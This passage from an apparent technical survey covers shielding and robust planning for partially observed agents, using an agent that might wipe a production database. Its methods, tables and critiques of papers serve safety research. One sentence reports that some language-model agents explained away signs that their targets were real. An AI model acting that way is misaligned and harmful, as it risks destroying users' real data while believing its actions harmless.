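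Another approach is to split the model into smaller ones, which leaves fewer subsets of cells to consider. Sixty-four cells that look the same have 1.8 × 10¹⁹ subsets, whereas four separate rooms of 16 cells have about 262,000 in total. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) builds a small model for each room, including the cells just outside it that the robot might enter. The method first computes the winning region of the room with the goal. In the neighbouring rooms, entering that region counts as reaching the goal, and the calculation continues until no region changes. These factored shields can miss a safe route that goes back through an earlier room, so they sometimes forbid more actions than a single shield for the whole model would.

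### Adding a shield to an online planner

Sheng and colleagues add shields to a Monte Carlo tree search that represents the belief as a set of sampled states, called particles. In prior pruning, the shield removes forbidden actions only from the options for the agent's next move. In on-the-fly backtracking, it also checks every simulated move and cuts off branches that could leave the winning region.

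The table shows average results over ten runs with factored shields. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1,000. In Obstacle the robot must avoid fixed obstacles, in Refuel it also must not run out of energy, and in Rocksample it must not sample dangerous rocks. No shielded run entered an unsafe state.

| Problem (states) | No shield: reward, unsafe visits | Prior pruning: reward | On-the-fly: reward |
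|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle (82) | 974, 1.9 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuel (470) | 742, 40.0 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel (1,081) | −199, 192.1 | −248 | 934 |
| Rocksample (4,157) | 1,001, 0.7 | 841 | 1,062 |
| Rocksample (37,000) | 1,013, 0.5 | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocksample (1.2 million) | 1,008, 1.9 | −119 | 540 |

Prior pruning often earned far less reward because its search still simulates later moves that the shield will forbid, so it overrates positions from which only those moves lead quickly to the goal. On-the-fly backtracking usually matched or beat the unshielded planner, but on the largest problem it earned little more than half as much and raised the search time per step from 0.87 to 1.40 seconds. A single shield for the whole model was not finished within the one-hour limit on three of the nine problems, including the two largest.

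Using particles weakens the guarantee, because if the particles miss an unlikely state, the shield checks a support that is too small. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk and rely on having enough particles. An agent can avoid the risk by computing the support exactly with the update rule above.

### Adding a shield to a learning agent

Without a shield, a learning agent learns that actions are harmful only by taking them. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, prevent this by masking the forbidden actions during training. They also tested whether an agent stays safe when it loses its shield after 1,000 episodes. The table gives the number of violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged across six grid problems, with at most one violation per episode.

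| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Shielded agents also tended to learn faster. In the maze, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it reaches the goal after about 47 steps and so receives a reward to learn from. An unshielded agent that received the support and the list of permitted actions as inputs, but could ignore them, did much worse in the maze than a shielded agent that saw only the raw observations.

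A shield can also reduce reward. In very short episodes of the refuelling problem, the unshielded agent often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery. The shielded agent turned back to recharge and ran out of time. Longer episodes removed this disadvantage.

### Combining shields for parts of the environment

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) applies model splitting to learning agents. It divides the grid into quadrants. On problems with an opponent, it divides the positions of both the agent and the opponent, which gives 16 submodels. Each submodel has its own shield and tracks the part of the support that falls within it. The agent may take an action only if all the shields permit it.

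The table compares the time needed to compute the shields, with a limit of 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

| Problem | States in full model | Time for one shield | States in a submodel | Time for all sub-shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | Timed out | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 10 × 10 | 1,201 | 816 s | 651 | 150 s |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | Timed out | 1,235 | 860 s |
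| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Intercept, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

The paper claims that its shields work in environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could handle, but these figures show a smaller gain. The largest model solved with one shield has 10,368 states, and the largest of known size solved with sub-shields has 49,235, about five times as many. A still larger version of Evade took 9,601 seconds, but the paper gives no size for the full model.

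Agents with sub-shields had no violations. They succeeded in 75% of runs during training, compared with 90% for agents with one shield and 25% for agents with none. After training, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95% of runs and the unshielded agents in 40%. The violation counts for unshielded agents are identical to those in the 2022 paper, which averaged over six problems instead of four, so they may not come from a new experiment.

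The paper's safety theorem guarantees only that the robot avoids failure states, so even a shield that blocks every action would satisfy it. Suppose the robot could be in either of two quadrants, one where only a move east is safe and one where only a move west is safe. Each quadrant's sub-shield permits only the move that is safe there, so together they block every move. A shield for the whole model would have forbidden the earlier action that led to this situation.

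### What the model has to get right

Building a shield requires less knowledge of the environment than computing risk does. Carr, Junges and colleagues prove that a shield for reaching a goal while avoiding a set of failure states remains valid even if the model's transition probabilities are wrong, as long as the model has exactly the right set of possible transitions. If the agent only has to avoid failure, the model must include every transition that can happen, but it may also include extra ones. (The sentence introducing this result in the paper reverses the condition, but the formula is correct.) When the agent also has to reach a goal, extra transitions are a problem because the shield may let it into a dead end that has an exit only in the model.

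These theorems assume that the observation model is correct. The support update also requires the model to list every observation that each state can produce. If the model leaves one out, the agent may discard the true state. The agent can detect the error if the support becomes empty, but usually the support contains another state that can explain the observation.

### The database example: one possibility too many or too few

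In the database example, "production" stays in the support however many "quiet" readings the agent gets, so the shield never permits a wipe, just as an agent that minimises the worst case never wipes. This would be true even if a production system looked quiet only once in a million checks.

Suppose the designer tries the check on 50 production systems and it returns "live" every time. The designer concludes that a production system cannot look quiet and removes that possibility from the model. A single "quiet" reading then reduces the support to {copy}, so the shield calculates a risk of zero and permits the wipe. But if the check misses 1% of production systems, 50 tests will reveal no miss about 60% of the time. With a prior of 0.1 for production, an agent that wipes after "quiet" will destroy a production system in one run in 1,000. If it runs the check at four in the morning, as in the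 earlier example, the rate could approach one run in ten.

So the shield forbids every wipe if the designer enters a probability of one in a million, and permits wipes after "quiet" if the designer enters zero. No finite number of tests can distinguish the two probabilities with certainty. The problem is especially serious when an agent perceives its surroundings through a neural network, which may occasionally mistake almost any state for another. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, found that support-based shields are sound but can be too conservative to use in such systems. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a shield that restricted movement so much that a trained policy did only slightly better than a random one.

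Some designs give up certainty to make the shield useful. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) replaces the support with a set of states that contains the true state with a probability the user chooses. Scarbro and Mangal estimate a range for the probability of each observation, and their shield permits an action only if it is sufficiently likely to be safe under every belief that fits those ranges.

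A designer can also keep the strict requirement and give the agent safer actions. If the agent can back up the database before the wipe and restore it afterwards, the wipe causes no permanent loss in either state, so the shield can permit it. But if the designer includes even a tiny chance of a failed restore in the model, the shield forbids the wipe again.

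## What a wrong observation model does to beliefs and guarantees

The planners and shields described so far rely on the agent's observation model. An agent can recover from some errors in its model by observing more, but others stay the same or get worse with every observation.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose the agent in the database example repeats its check and gets three "live" readings. As before, 10% of databases are production, and the check returns "live" for 80% of production databases and 20% of copies. The table shows how four mistaken assumptions would change the agent's belief.

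| Agent's mistake | Its probability of production | Correct probability | Effect of more "live" readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from a prior of 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.88 | The error shrinks |
| Expects copies to look live 80% of the time | 0.1 | 0.88 | The belief never moves |
| Counts one reading three times | 0.88 | 0.31 | Each further copy makes the agent surer |
| Starts from a prior of zero | 0 | 0.88 | The belief never moves |

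The agent with the wrong prior still knows how the check works, so each "live" reading correctly multiplies its odds of production by 4. Three "live" readings raise the odds from 1 to 999 to 64 to 999, a probability of 0.06. The correct odds stay 111 times the agent's, but the two probabilities converge as both approach 1. Once "live" readings outnumber "quiet" ones by ten, the agent's probability is 0.999 and the correct one is 0.99999. In a production system this takes about 17 checks on average, and the agent may act before then. After two "live" readings its probability is 0.016, so a rule that permits a wipe below 0.05 would let it proceed, although the correct probability is 0.64.

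This kind of recovery is an instance of filter stability. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) gives the condition that the wrong prior must assign some probability to every state the true prior allows. *Converse Results on Filter Stability Criteria and Stochastic Non-Linear Observability* (2018) derives stability from observability, which roughly means that the measurements reveal enough about the hidden state. The agent can therefore recover even though the database never changes type.

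The agent in the second row has the wrong likelihood. It thinks someone has staged the copies to look live, so it expects a "live" reading with probability 0.8 from either a production database or a copy. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a thousand "live" readings would leave its probability of production at 0.1. If it expected copies to read "live" with probability 0.9, ten "live" readings would lower its probability of production to 0.033. Some language-model agents in 2026 similarly explained away signs that their targets were real.

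An agent with this error is least likely to notice the error when in danger. In a production system, 80% of its readings are "live", as it predicted. The observations contradict its model only in a copy, where 80% of the readings are "quiet".

In the third row, the agent treats readings with a common cause as independent, as in the earlier example of five checks at four in the morning. A log, a dashboard and a status page may all take their figures from one traffic counter. If all three show "quiet", the agent lowers the probability of production to 0.0017, but the correct figure is 0.027. The designer can fix this by adding the shared cause, such as the condition of the counter, to the hidden state.

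Bayesian updating can never raise a prior of zero, as with the agent that rounded its belief. A zero in the likelihood can also rule out a state permanently after a single observation, as with the shield whose model assigned zero probability to a production system looking quiet.

### How a safety guarantee fails without warning

*Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes a component that maintains a belief state for a language model and proves that the combined agent plans correctly on that belief. According to the paper, if the model is learned from data, the guarantee is only as good as the learned model, and if the model is misspecified, "none of the guarantees survive". The paper notes that classical planners have the same weakness.

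In the database example, the agent checks once and wipes only after "quiet". It calculates an expected harm of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which is within the limit of 0.05. But suppose the check actually returns "quiet" on a production system with probability 0.6, not 0.2, perhaps because the customers' traffic has moved to a channel that the check doesn't measure. The expected harm is then 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, which exceeds the limit. The agent thinks that one wipe in 37 destroys a production system, but the true figure is one in 13.

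The agent cannot notice this during the run, because it gets one reading, and either reading is possible under its model. An operator who logs the readings from many runs would also struggle to notice it. Most of the databases are copies, so the share of "quiet" readings rises only from 74% to 78%, and this difference would take about 480 runs to reach two standard errors. Records of the damage would reveal the error sooner. Under the agent's model, the operator should expect two lost production systems in 100 runs, but would see six on average. A count that high would occur less than 2% of the time if the model were correct.

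Robots that plan with a learned model of their environment face the same problem. *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes that prediction errors can make a robot's safety filter too cautious or, more dangerously, overconfident in unsafe regions. Its method estimates the model's error from the robot's observations during operation and uses it to correct the safety estimate. The method needs a stream of observations to compare with predictions, and an agent that checks only once doesn't have one.

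### How far the check may degrade

The designer can ask in advance how bad the check may get before the policy breaks its limit. Let q be the true probability of "quiet" in production. If the limit applies to total expected harm, the condition is

0.1 × q ≤ 0.05, so q ≤ 0.5

If the limit applies to the belief after "quiet", as under the recursive constraint, the condition is

0.1q / (0.1q + 0.72) ≤ 0.05, so q ≤ 0.036 / 0.095 ≈ 0.38

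The second condition is stricter because it covers only the runs in which the agent wipes. Runs in which it stops no longer bring down the average.

The designer can use these figures to judge whether the check has been tested enough. Suppose the designer runs it on 20 production systems and gets four "quiet" readings, which matches the assumed rate of 0.2. If q were really 0.5, four or fewer "quiet" readings would occur only 0.6% of the time, so the test is good evidence that total harm is within the limit. If q were 0.38, four or fewer would occur 7% of the time, so the test is weaker evidence that harm is within the stricter limit. Both conclusions hold only if the designer ran the tests under the conditions in which the agent will work.

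Errors in other parts of the model also reduce this margin. If 20% of databases were production, q could rise only to 0.25 before total harm exceeded the limit. If copies also looked quiet less often than the model assumes, a "quiet" reading would be weaker evidence of a copy. When both probabilities of "quiet" may be wrong by the same amount, the belief after "quiet" stays within 0.05 only if that amount is at most 0.12.

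### The largest tolerable error for any policy

For larger problems, a designer needs an algorithm to find this margin. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) remarks that far fewer studies examine robustness to model errors in partially observed problems than in fully observed ones. Much of this work starts from a given error and bounds the loss. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, reverse the question. They fix a policy and an acceptable loss Δ, and look for the largest error δ that the policy can tolerate:

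maximise δ, subject to V(O) − V(O′) ≤ Δ for every O′ within δ of O

Here O is the assumed observation model, O′ is a possible true one, and V is the policy's expected total reward under each. "Within δ" means no observation probability differs by more than δ between O and O′. Any number of these probabilities may differ at once, but an observation that is impossible in a state under O must also be impossible in that state under O′.

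Kraske and colleagues call this the policy observation robustness problem and solve it as follows:

1. Write the policy as a finite-state controller. This is a set of memory nodes, each with an action, and rules for which node comes next after each observation.
2. Combine the controller with the POMDP. The result is a Markov chain, a process that moves between pairs of a hidden state and a memory node with known probabilities.
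3. For a trial value of δ, replace each observation probability with a range and compute the policy's lowest possible value.
4. If the loss is acceptable, try a larger δ, and otherwise a smaller one, halving the interval each time.

The last step works because every model within a small δ is also within a larger one, so the worst case cannot improve as δ grows. In the database example, the designer could use harm as a negative reward and allow it to rise by 0.03, from 0.02 to 0.05. The first trial, δ = 0.5, allows q to reach 0.7 and harm to reach 0.07, which is too high. At δ = 0.25, harm is at most 0.045, which is acceptable. At δ = 0.375, it can reach 0.0575, which is too high. The search converges to δ = 0.3, which matches the limit of 0.5 on q, and 24 halvings are enough for a precision of one in ten million.

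The paper distinguishes errors that are fixed for each state and action from errors that may also vary with the history. Its example is a rover that has to cross a patch of sand and gets stuck if the sand is either large-grained and angular or small-grained and smooth. Suppose the sand is large-grained and angular, and the rover measures size first, then texture. If it gets the size right, misreading the texture as smooth sends it into the sand. If it gets the size wrong, the same misreading of the texture keeps it out. A fixed tendency to misread the texture does harm in the first case and good in the second, while an error that varies with the history can do harm in both. For a 10% loss, the rover's policy tolerates a fixed error of 0.1078 but a history-dependent error of 0.1006.

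The history-dependent version gives the safer answer and is also easier to compute. Kraske and colleagues prove that the worst case needs to vary only with the controller's current node, so it can be calculated exactly in polynomial time. For a rock-sampling problem with 6,273 states, the history-dependent version took about six minutes and the fixed version three and a half hours. The largest problem they solved had 16,385 states and took 31 minutes.

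The tolerable error varies greatly between problems. The table lists it for three standard problems, including one in which a carer must infer from a baby's crying whether the baby is hungry.

| Problem | 5% loss allowed | 25% loss allowed | 85% loss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.0031 | 0.0149 | 0.0469 |
| Rock sampling, 5 × 5 grid | 0.1413 | 0.7063 | 1 |
| Crying baby | 0.0268 | 0.1405 | 0.4980 |

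In the tiger problem, the agent loses 5% of its reward if the accuracy of listening falls from 0.85 to about 0.847. With the policy described earlier, an agent with the higher accuracy opens the wrong door 3.0% of the time and earns an average of about 4.0 per door after the penalty for listening. At the lower accuracy, it opens the wrong door 3.2% of the time. A wrong door yields 110 less reward than a right one, so the extra errors account for most of the 5% loss. A designer would need about 53,000 test readings to measure the accuracy of listening to within 0.0031. A guarantee for this policy therefore depends on a precision that few designers could verify for a real sensor.

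The tolerance of 1 for rock sampling means that even with the worst sensor the analysis allows, the rover loses no more than 35% of its reward. A bad sensor can still be unsafe, because the analysis covers only the total that the designer chose to measure. If that total is mostly ordinary reward with a little rare harm, a policy can look robust even when the harm has multiplied. The designer should therefore also analyze harm on its own.

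In a factory example, Kraske and colleagues measure the share of failing parts that an inspection policy accepts. They compare a policy designed for a machine with 99% accuracy to one designed for a machine with about 90%. Each policy accepts about one in 100 failing parts when used with its own machine, but the second tolerates much larger measurement errors. Two policies with the same calculated harm can therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on the observation model being right.

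A policy can gain this kind of margin by requiring more evidence. If the agent in the database example wipes only after two independent "quiet" readings, the expected harm is 0.1 × q², and q can rise to 0.71 before harm exceeds 0.05. The agent also wipes fewer copies, so its reward falls from 6.4 to 4.06. If both readings come from the same traffic counter, the second adds no evidence, and q can again rise only to 0.5.

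The analysis also leaves any observation probability that the designer set to zero unchanged. If the designer assumes that production systems never look quiet, that probability stays at zero for every δ. The calculated harm is then zero in all the models considered, so the policy appears to tolerate any error. The dynamics and the starting belief must also be correct. A single δ doesn't show which observation probabilities most need testing, which the paper lists as future work.

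*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) studies a similar question for agents that act on images. An adversary can change each image by a limited amount, and the agent must never enter an unsafe state. The algorithm finds the states the agent might infer from the altered image and the actions it might then take, and simulates where each action leads. It returns an amount of change that provably cannot lead to an unsafe state within a set number of steps. This guarantee is stronger than a limit on average loss, but it covers only small changes to the input and assumes a deterministic environment. It would not cover, for example, a production system that really is quiet at night.

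### Where beliefs settle when every hypothesis is wrong

When the hidden state keeps changing, small errors in the observation model may do limited damage. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds the expected error in the belief by adding the error from each update to what remains of the earlier error. If each step adds an error of at most e and keeps at most a share α of the old error, the total never exceeds e/(1 − α), which is 0.1 when e = 0.01 and α = 0.9. In the database example, errors can instead build up until the agent is certain of something false.

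Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, described what happens to beliefs in such cases. As observations accumulate, the posterior (the belief after updating) becomes confined to a set of hypotheses that he called the asymptotic carrier. If one of the agent's hypotheses is true, this set contains only the truth. If none is true, it contains the hypotheses that fit best. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) gives the formal version for independent observations from one fixed distribution P. The best-fitting hypotheses θ are those that minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

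D(θ) = Σₒ P(o) log( P(o) / P_θ(o) )

where P_θ(o) is the probability of observation o under hypothesis θ. The divergence is zero if θ predicts the observations perfectly and grows as its predictions get worse. With each observation, the log odds between two hypotheses change on average by the difference between their divergences, so the better-fitting one eventually wins.

Suppose the agent is in a production system that returns "quiet" 60% of the time. Its model says that production systems return "quiet" 20% of the time and copies 80%, so neither hypothesis is right. The divergence from the true distribution is 0.38 for "production" and 0.10 for "copy". The odds of production shrink by a typical factor of 1.3 with each reading, and the agent becomes certain that it is in a copy. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) uses the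 same three probabilities in an abstract example, in which the posterior concentrates on 0.8.

Taking more readings makes this agent more dangerous. Suppose it takes an odd number of independent readings and wipes if most are "quiet". Whenever it wipes, the probability of production it calculates is at most 0.027.

| Number of checks | Expected harm the agent calculates | True expected harm |
|---|---|---|
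| 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.068 |
| 21 | 0.0001 | 0.083 |

With enough checks, the agent wipes practically every production system it meets, while its calculated risk approaches zero.

Convergence does not imply safety because the KL divergence measures only how well a hypothesis predicts observations, not how much harm acting on it would cause. "Copy" predicts the readings better than "production" does, but an agent that acts on it destroys customers' data. More generally, Grünwald and van Ommen point out that the hypothesis with the lowest divergence is the best available one for prediction under the logarithmic score and for some related tasks, but not necessarily for others.

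High confidence is not evidence of safety either. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) proves that when the model is wrong, Bayesian credible sets are not valid confidence sets. A range with 95% posterior probability need not contain the best-fitting value in 95% of repeated experiments.

The belief may also fail to settle. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point even if the model is wrong, but his earlier paper showed by example that it need not converge. If a production system is quiet exactly half the time, "production" and "copy" fit equally well. Each reading still moves the odds by a factor of 4, so the odds drift up and down without limit. Grünwald and van Ommen calculate that, after any number n of readings, there is at least a 32% chance that one hypothesis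 has a probability of roughly 2^(−√n/2) or less. After 400 readings that is about one in a thousand, and which hypothesis it is depends on luck. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, note that when an agent's actions affect the evidence, those actions sometimes never converge.

With many hypotheses, belief may not concentrate on the best one within a reasonable time, even if that one is unique. Grünwald and van Ommen fitted regression models that assumed the same noise everywhere to data in which about half the points had no noise. Bayesian inference favoured needlessly complex models, and with up to about 100 data points its squared prediction error was about three times that of the best model available. To correct this, they raise the likelihood to a power η below 1, so that each observation counts for less, and learn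 η from the data. In the database example, η = 1/3 would make three copies of a reading count as one. Lowering η would not help the agent whose production system is quiet 60% of the time, because each reading would still move its belief in the wrong direction on average, only more slowly.

Repeated readings give that agent a chance to discover that its model is wrong. Suppose 12 of its 21 readings are "quiet". If the model were correct, a copy would return 12 or fewer "quiet" readings only 1.4% of the time, and a production system would return 12 or more only 0.02% of the time. Neither hypothesis fits, but Bayes' rule only compares them with each other, so the agent's probability of production is still 0.0017. To catch the error, the agent has to test separately whether its best hypothesis explains the readings. This test would not help the agent that expects copies to look live as often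 as production systems do, because in production its readings match its predictions.

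## Choosing actions when several observation models are possible

When a designer suspects that the agent's check is faulty but doesn't know whether it is, the agent can still act by a rule that allows for several observation models. It can assign a probability to each possible fault, plan for the worst model on a list, or look for the most alarming theory that is still plausible given the evidence.

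### Making the sensor's condition part of the hidden state

An agent can treat the condition of its sensor as part of the hidden state. Each hidden state then describes the environment and the sensor, and the ordinary Bayes update revises the agent's beliefs about both.

Suppose the agent in the database example can repeat its check. With probability 0.9 the check is sound, so its readings are independent and come up "quiet" 20% of the time in production and 80% in a copy. With probability 0.1 the check is dead and always returns "quiet". After n "quiet" readings in a row, the four hidden states have these weights, which the agent then scales to add up to one:

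- production with a sound check: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ
- production with a dead check: 0.1 × 0.1
- copy with a sound check: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ
- copy with a dead check: 0.9 × 0.1

| "Quiet" readings in a row | Probability that the check is dead | Probability of production | The same, for an agent sure that the check is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.037 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.021 | 0.0017 |
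| 10 | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.0000001 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.091 | Practically 0 |

The first few "quiet" readings lower the probability that the database is production, because copies look quiet more often. But even in a copy, a working check returns ten "quiet" readings in a row only 11% of the time, so a long run suggests that the check is dead. Readings from a dead check give no information about the database, so the probability of production drifts back towards its starting value of 0.1. If the agent may wipe the database only when that probability is at most 0.05, it may do so after one "quiet" reading but not after ten.

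The limit applies to how strongly the agent believes a system is in production when it wipes it, not to total harm. An agent that wipes only after ten "quiet" readings destroys a production system in 1% of runs, compared with 2.8% for an agent that wipes after one. But the ten-reading rule violates the limit because it also prevents most harmless wipes, so production systems make up a larger share of the wipes that remain.

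A single "live" reading proves that the check works. If it comes after nine "quiet" readings, it cuts the probability that the target is a production database from 0.048 to less than two in a million, because the agent now knows that the nine earlier readings came from a working check. The agent can also prove that the check works by first running it on a database it knows to be production. If that returns "live", one "quiet" reading from the target gives a probability of 0.027, and two give 0.007.

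The same construction works when the accuracy of a sensor is unknown. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes the Bayes-adaptive POMDP, in which the hidden state includes the agent's knowledge of the dynamics and of the observation model. *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) explains that if the agent could see the states, it could count how often each observation followed each state. For example, eight "live" and two "quiet" readings from production systems would suggest that a production system gives a "live" reading 80% of the time. Since the agent cannot see the states, it doesn't know which count to raise after a reading. It therefore makes the counts part of the hidden state and keeps a belief over them.

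This turns learning about the sensor into a planning problem, and the agent can weigh the drawbacks of a test against what it would reveal. But the counts can grow without limit, and the state space is infinite in the multiagent version the paper studies, so planners have to approximate.

If the prior is correct, the agent's estimate of expected harm is correct too. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018) notes that the method needs a starting belief over both the state and the dynamics, and the result can depend heavily on that belief. If the designer sets the prior probability of a dead check to 0.01 instead of 0.1, the agent may wipe after as many as 20 "quiet" readings in a row.

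Where faults occur also matters. Suppose a firewall blocks the check on half of all production systems but on only one copy in 18. Overall, 10% of checks are still dead, but after one "quiet" reading the probability that the system is in production is 0.076, so the agent should not wipe it.

More readings may not correct such a prior. If 60% of the readings from a database are "quiet", the database could be an unusually quiet production system or an unusually busy copy. If both explanations predict the same frequencies, further readings from the same database cannot separate them. The agent's belief then depends on how plausible the designer thought each explanation was.

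### Planning for the worst model in a set

Probabilities are especially hard to justify when an attacker may cause the faults. *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing* (2021) studies a player who mistakes sensor failures caused by an attacker for random ones. In its example, one opening action guarantees success if all the sensors work. If a sensor can fail, that action no longer guarantees success, because the player may be unable to tell two states apart, and no action is sure to succeed from both.

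A robust POMDP replaces the single model with a set of models and has the agent choose the policy whose worst result over the set is best:

max over π, min over i, of Vᵢ(π)

Here Vᵢ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π if model i is true. A designer who keeps cost separate from reward must also require the policy to meet the cost limit under every model.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen et al., 2025) studies finite sets of models, such as those that arise when several experts disagree. It proves that any such set is equivalent to a single POMDP whose hidden state includes which model is true, with an opponent choosing the starting belief over the models. The dead check uses the same construction, but with the designer's prior instead of the worst possible one.

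In the database example, suppose the agent checks once and wipes after "quiet". If x is the probability that the check is dead, the expected harm is 0.02 + 0.08x. A designer who sets x to 0.1 gets an expected harm of 0.028. If x could be anything from 0 to 1, a robust planner has to allow for x = 1, where the expected harm is 0.1 and exceeds a limit of 0.05. The plan stays within that limit for any x up to 0.375, so a designer who is confident that fewer than a third of checks are dead rules out a useful plan by leaving x unrestricted.

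The algorithm of Bovy and colleagues looks for a robust policy by repeatedly finding the starting belief at which its current plans do worst, then improving the plans for that belief. The final policy picks one of several plans at random, because a mixture can protect against models under which a single plan would do badly.

In tests where a rover samples rocks, the robust policy earned almost as much reward as the best policy for each individual model, and far more than a policy designed for the wrong model would in the worst case. However, computing the robust policy was slow. On a small grid, it took 2.1 times as long as solving every model separately when there were two models, 18 times with three and 65 times with four.

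Differences in sensors were easier to handle than differences in dynamics. In a problem about protecting an endangered bird, the algorithm solved all five three-state versions within an hour when the models shared their dynamics, but only one of the five when the dynamics differed as well. It solved none of the versions with four or five states.

### Who chooses the set, and whether the model can change

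The guarantee of a robust policy covers only the models in the set, so it may not cover the real sensor if the designer includes too few. But adding a model can never raise the worst-case reward, and including every imaginable fault may leave the agent with nothing useful to do. Kraske and colleagues point out that designers often lack precise ranges for their models' parameters, since it is hard to say exactly how well calibrated a perception system is. If experts supply the models, they must all measure reward on the same scale, or the choice of units can affect which model determines the policy.

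Some methods add models to the set that the designer didn't intend to include. Many robust planners assume rectangularity, which means that the uncertain probabilities in different states vary independently. Suppose the agent starts with a 0.1 probability that it is in production rather than a copy. One expert thinks that production looks quiet 20% of the time and that copies look quiet 80% of the time. Another, thinking of the early morning, says 90% and 95%. After a "quiet" reading, the probability of production is 0.027 under the first expert's model and 0.095 under the second's. A rectangular set also contains a model that combines 90% for production with 80% for copies, which gives 0.11. In that model "quiet" is evidence of production, although both experts treat it as evidence of a copy. Bovy and colleagues avoid this by not mixing probabilities from different experts' models.

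The designer must also decide whether the observation model stays the same throughout a run. Suppose the check is either sound or dead, and the agent first tests it on a known production system. The agent continues only if the test returns "live", and then wipes the target if it looks quiet. If the check's condition is fixed, this plan causes an expected harm to customers of 0.016 with a sound check and none with a dead one. But if the check can be sound during the test and dead afterwards, the expected harm can reach 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, which is over the limit.

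*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) describes this choice as a game between the agent and an opponent called nature, which chooses the uncertain probabilities. Stickiness refers to when nature's choices become fixed. In the paper's drone example, a dented blade causes an unknown but constant drift, whereas wind can change the drift at every step. One intermediate case is a town that moves its drone monitors around before settling on permanent positions.

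When the agent sees the state and the set of models is rectangular, fixed and changing models give the same optimal value. The agent then needs no memory, so nature gains nothing by changing the model. Under partial observability the agent needs memory, and nature can lower the agent's reward by changing the model in response to what has happened so far. In one small example, the best guaranteed reward is 66.7 if the model is fixed and 65.5 if it can change.

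The order of moves can matter much more. In another of their examples, nature chooses a probability that affects the agent's two actions in opposite ways. The agent can guarantee only 30 if nature sees the action before choosing, but 150 if nature has to choose first.

A policy that is safe against a changing model is also safe against a fixed one, so a designer who is unsure can assume change and accept the lost reward. Published methods don't always make clear which assumption they use. Bovy and colleagues classify six methods and find that four allow the model to change. One of the four, Saghafian's 2018 method, is presented as solving a problem with a fixed model, but its algorithm solves the problem with a changing model.

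### Bounding harm over the plausible theories

Robust planning gives a model that the evidence has almost ruled out the same weight as one that fits perfectly. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses evidence to narrow the set of models. It considers a guardrail that rejects an action if the probability of harm is too high under at least one sufficiently plausible theory.

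A theory here is a complete probability distribution over sequences of observations, together with a probability of harm for each possible action. The guardrail starts with a prior probability P(i) for each theory i and updates it by Bayes' rule. Let i* be the true theory and δ the tolerated probability that the guarantee fails. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(i* | observations up to t) ≥ δ P(i*) at every time t

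The true theory may lose support through bad luck, but it is unlikely ever to lose almost all of it. The proof uses the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability, which never increases on average when observations follow that theory. The paper compares it to the price of a stock that no one can expect to profit from holding. If the probability that the price ever reached 1/δ times its starting value were greater than δ, an investor could make an expected profit by buying the stock and selling it if it reached that price.

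The guardrail then ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all the more probable ones. If α < δP(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in this set at every step, and therefore

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the set

The bound holds even when observations depend on one another and on the agent's past actions. When observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable, and a simpler search for a single cautious theory is enough. But that result doesn't establish how many observations the search needs before its answer is safe.

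### A small case of the harm bound

Suppose there are three theories about the check in the database example: it is sound (prior 0.8), weak (prior 0.1) or dead (prior 0.1). A weak check returns "quiet" for 60% of readings in production and 80% in copies. After one "quiet" reading from the target, the probability that a wipe does harm is 0.027 if the check is sound, 0.077 if it is weak and 0.1 if it is dead.

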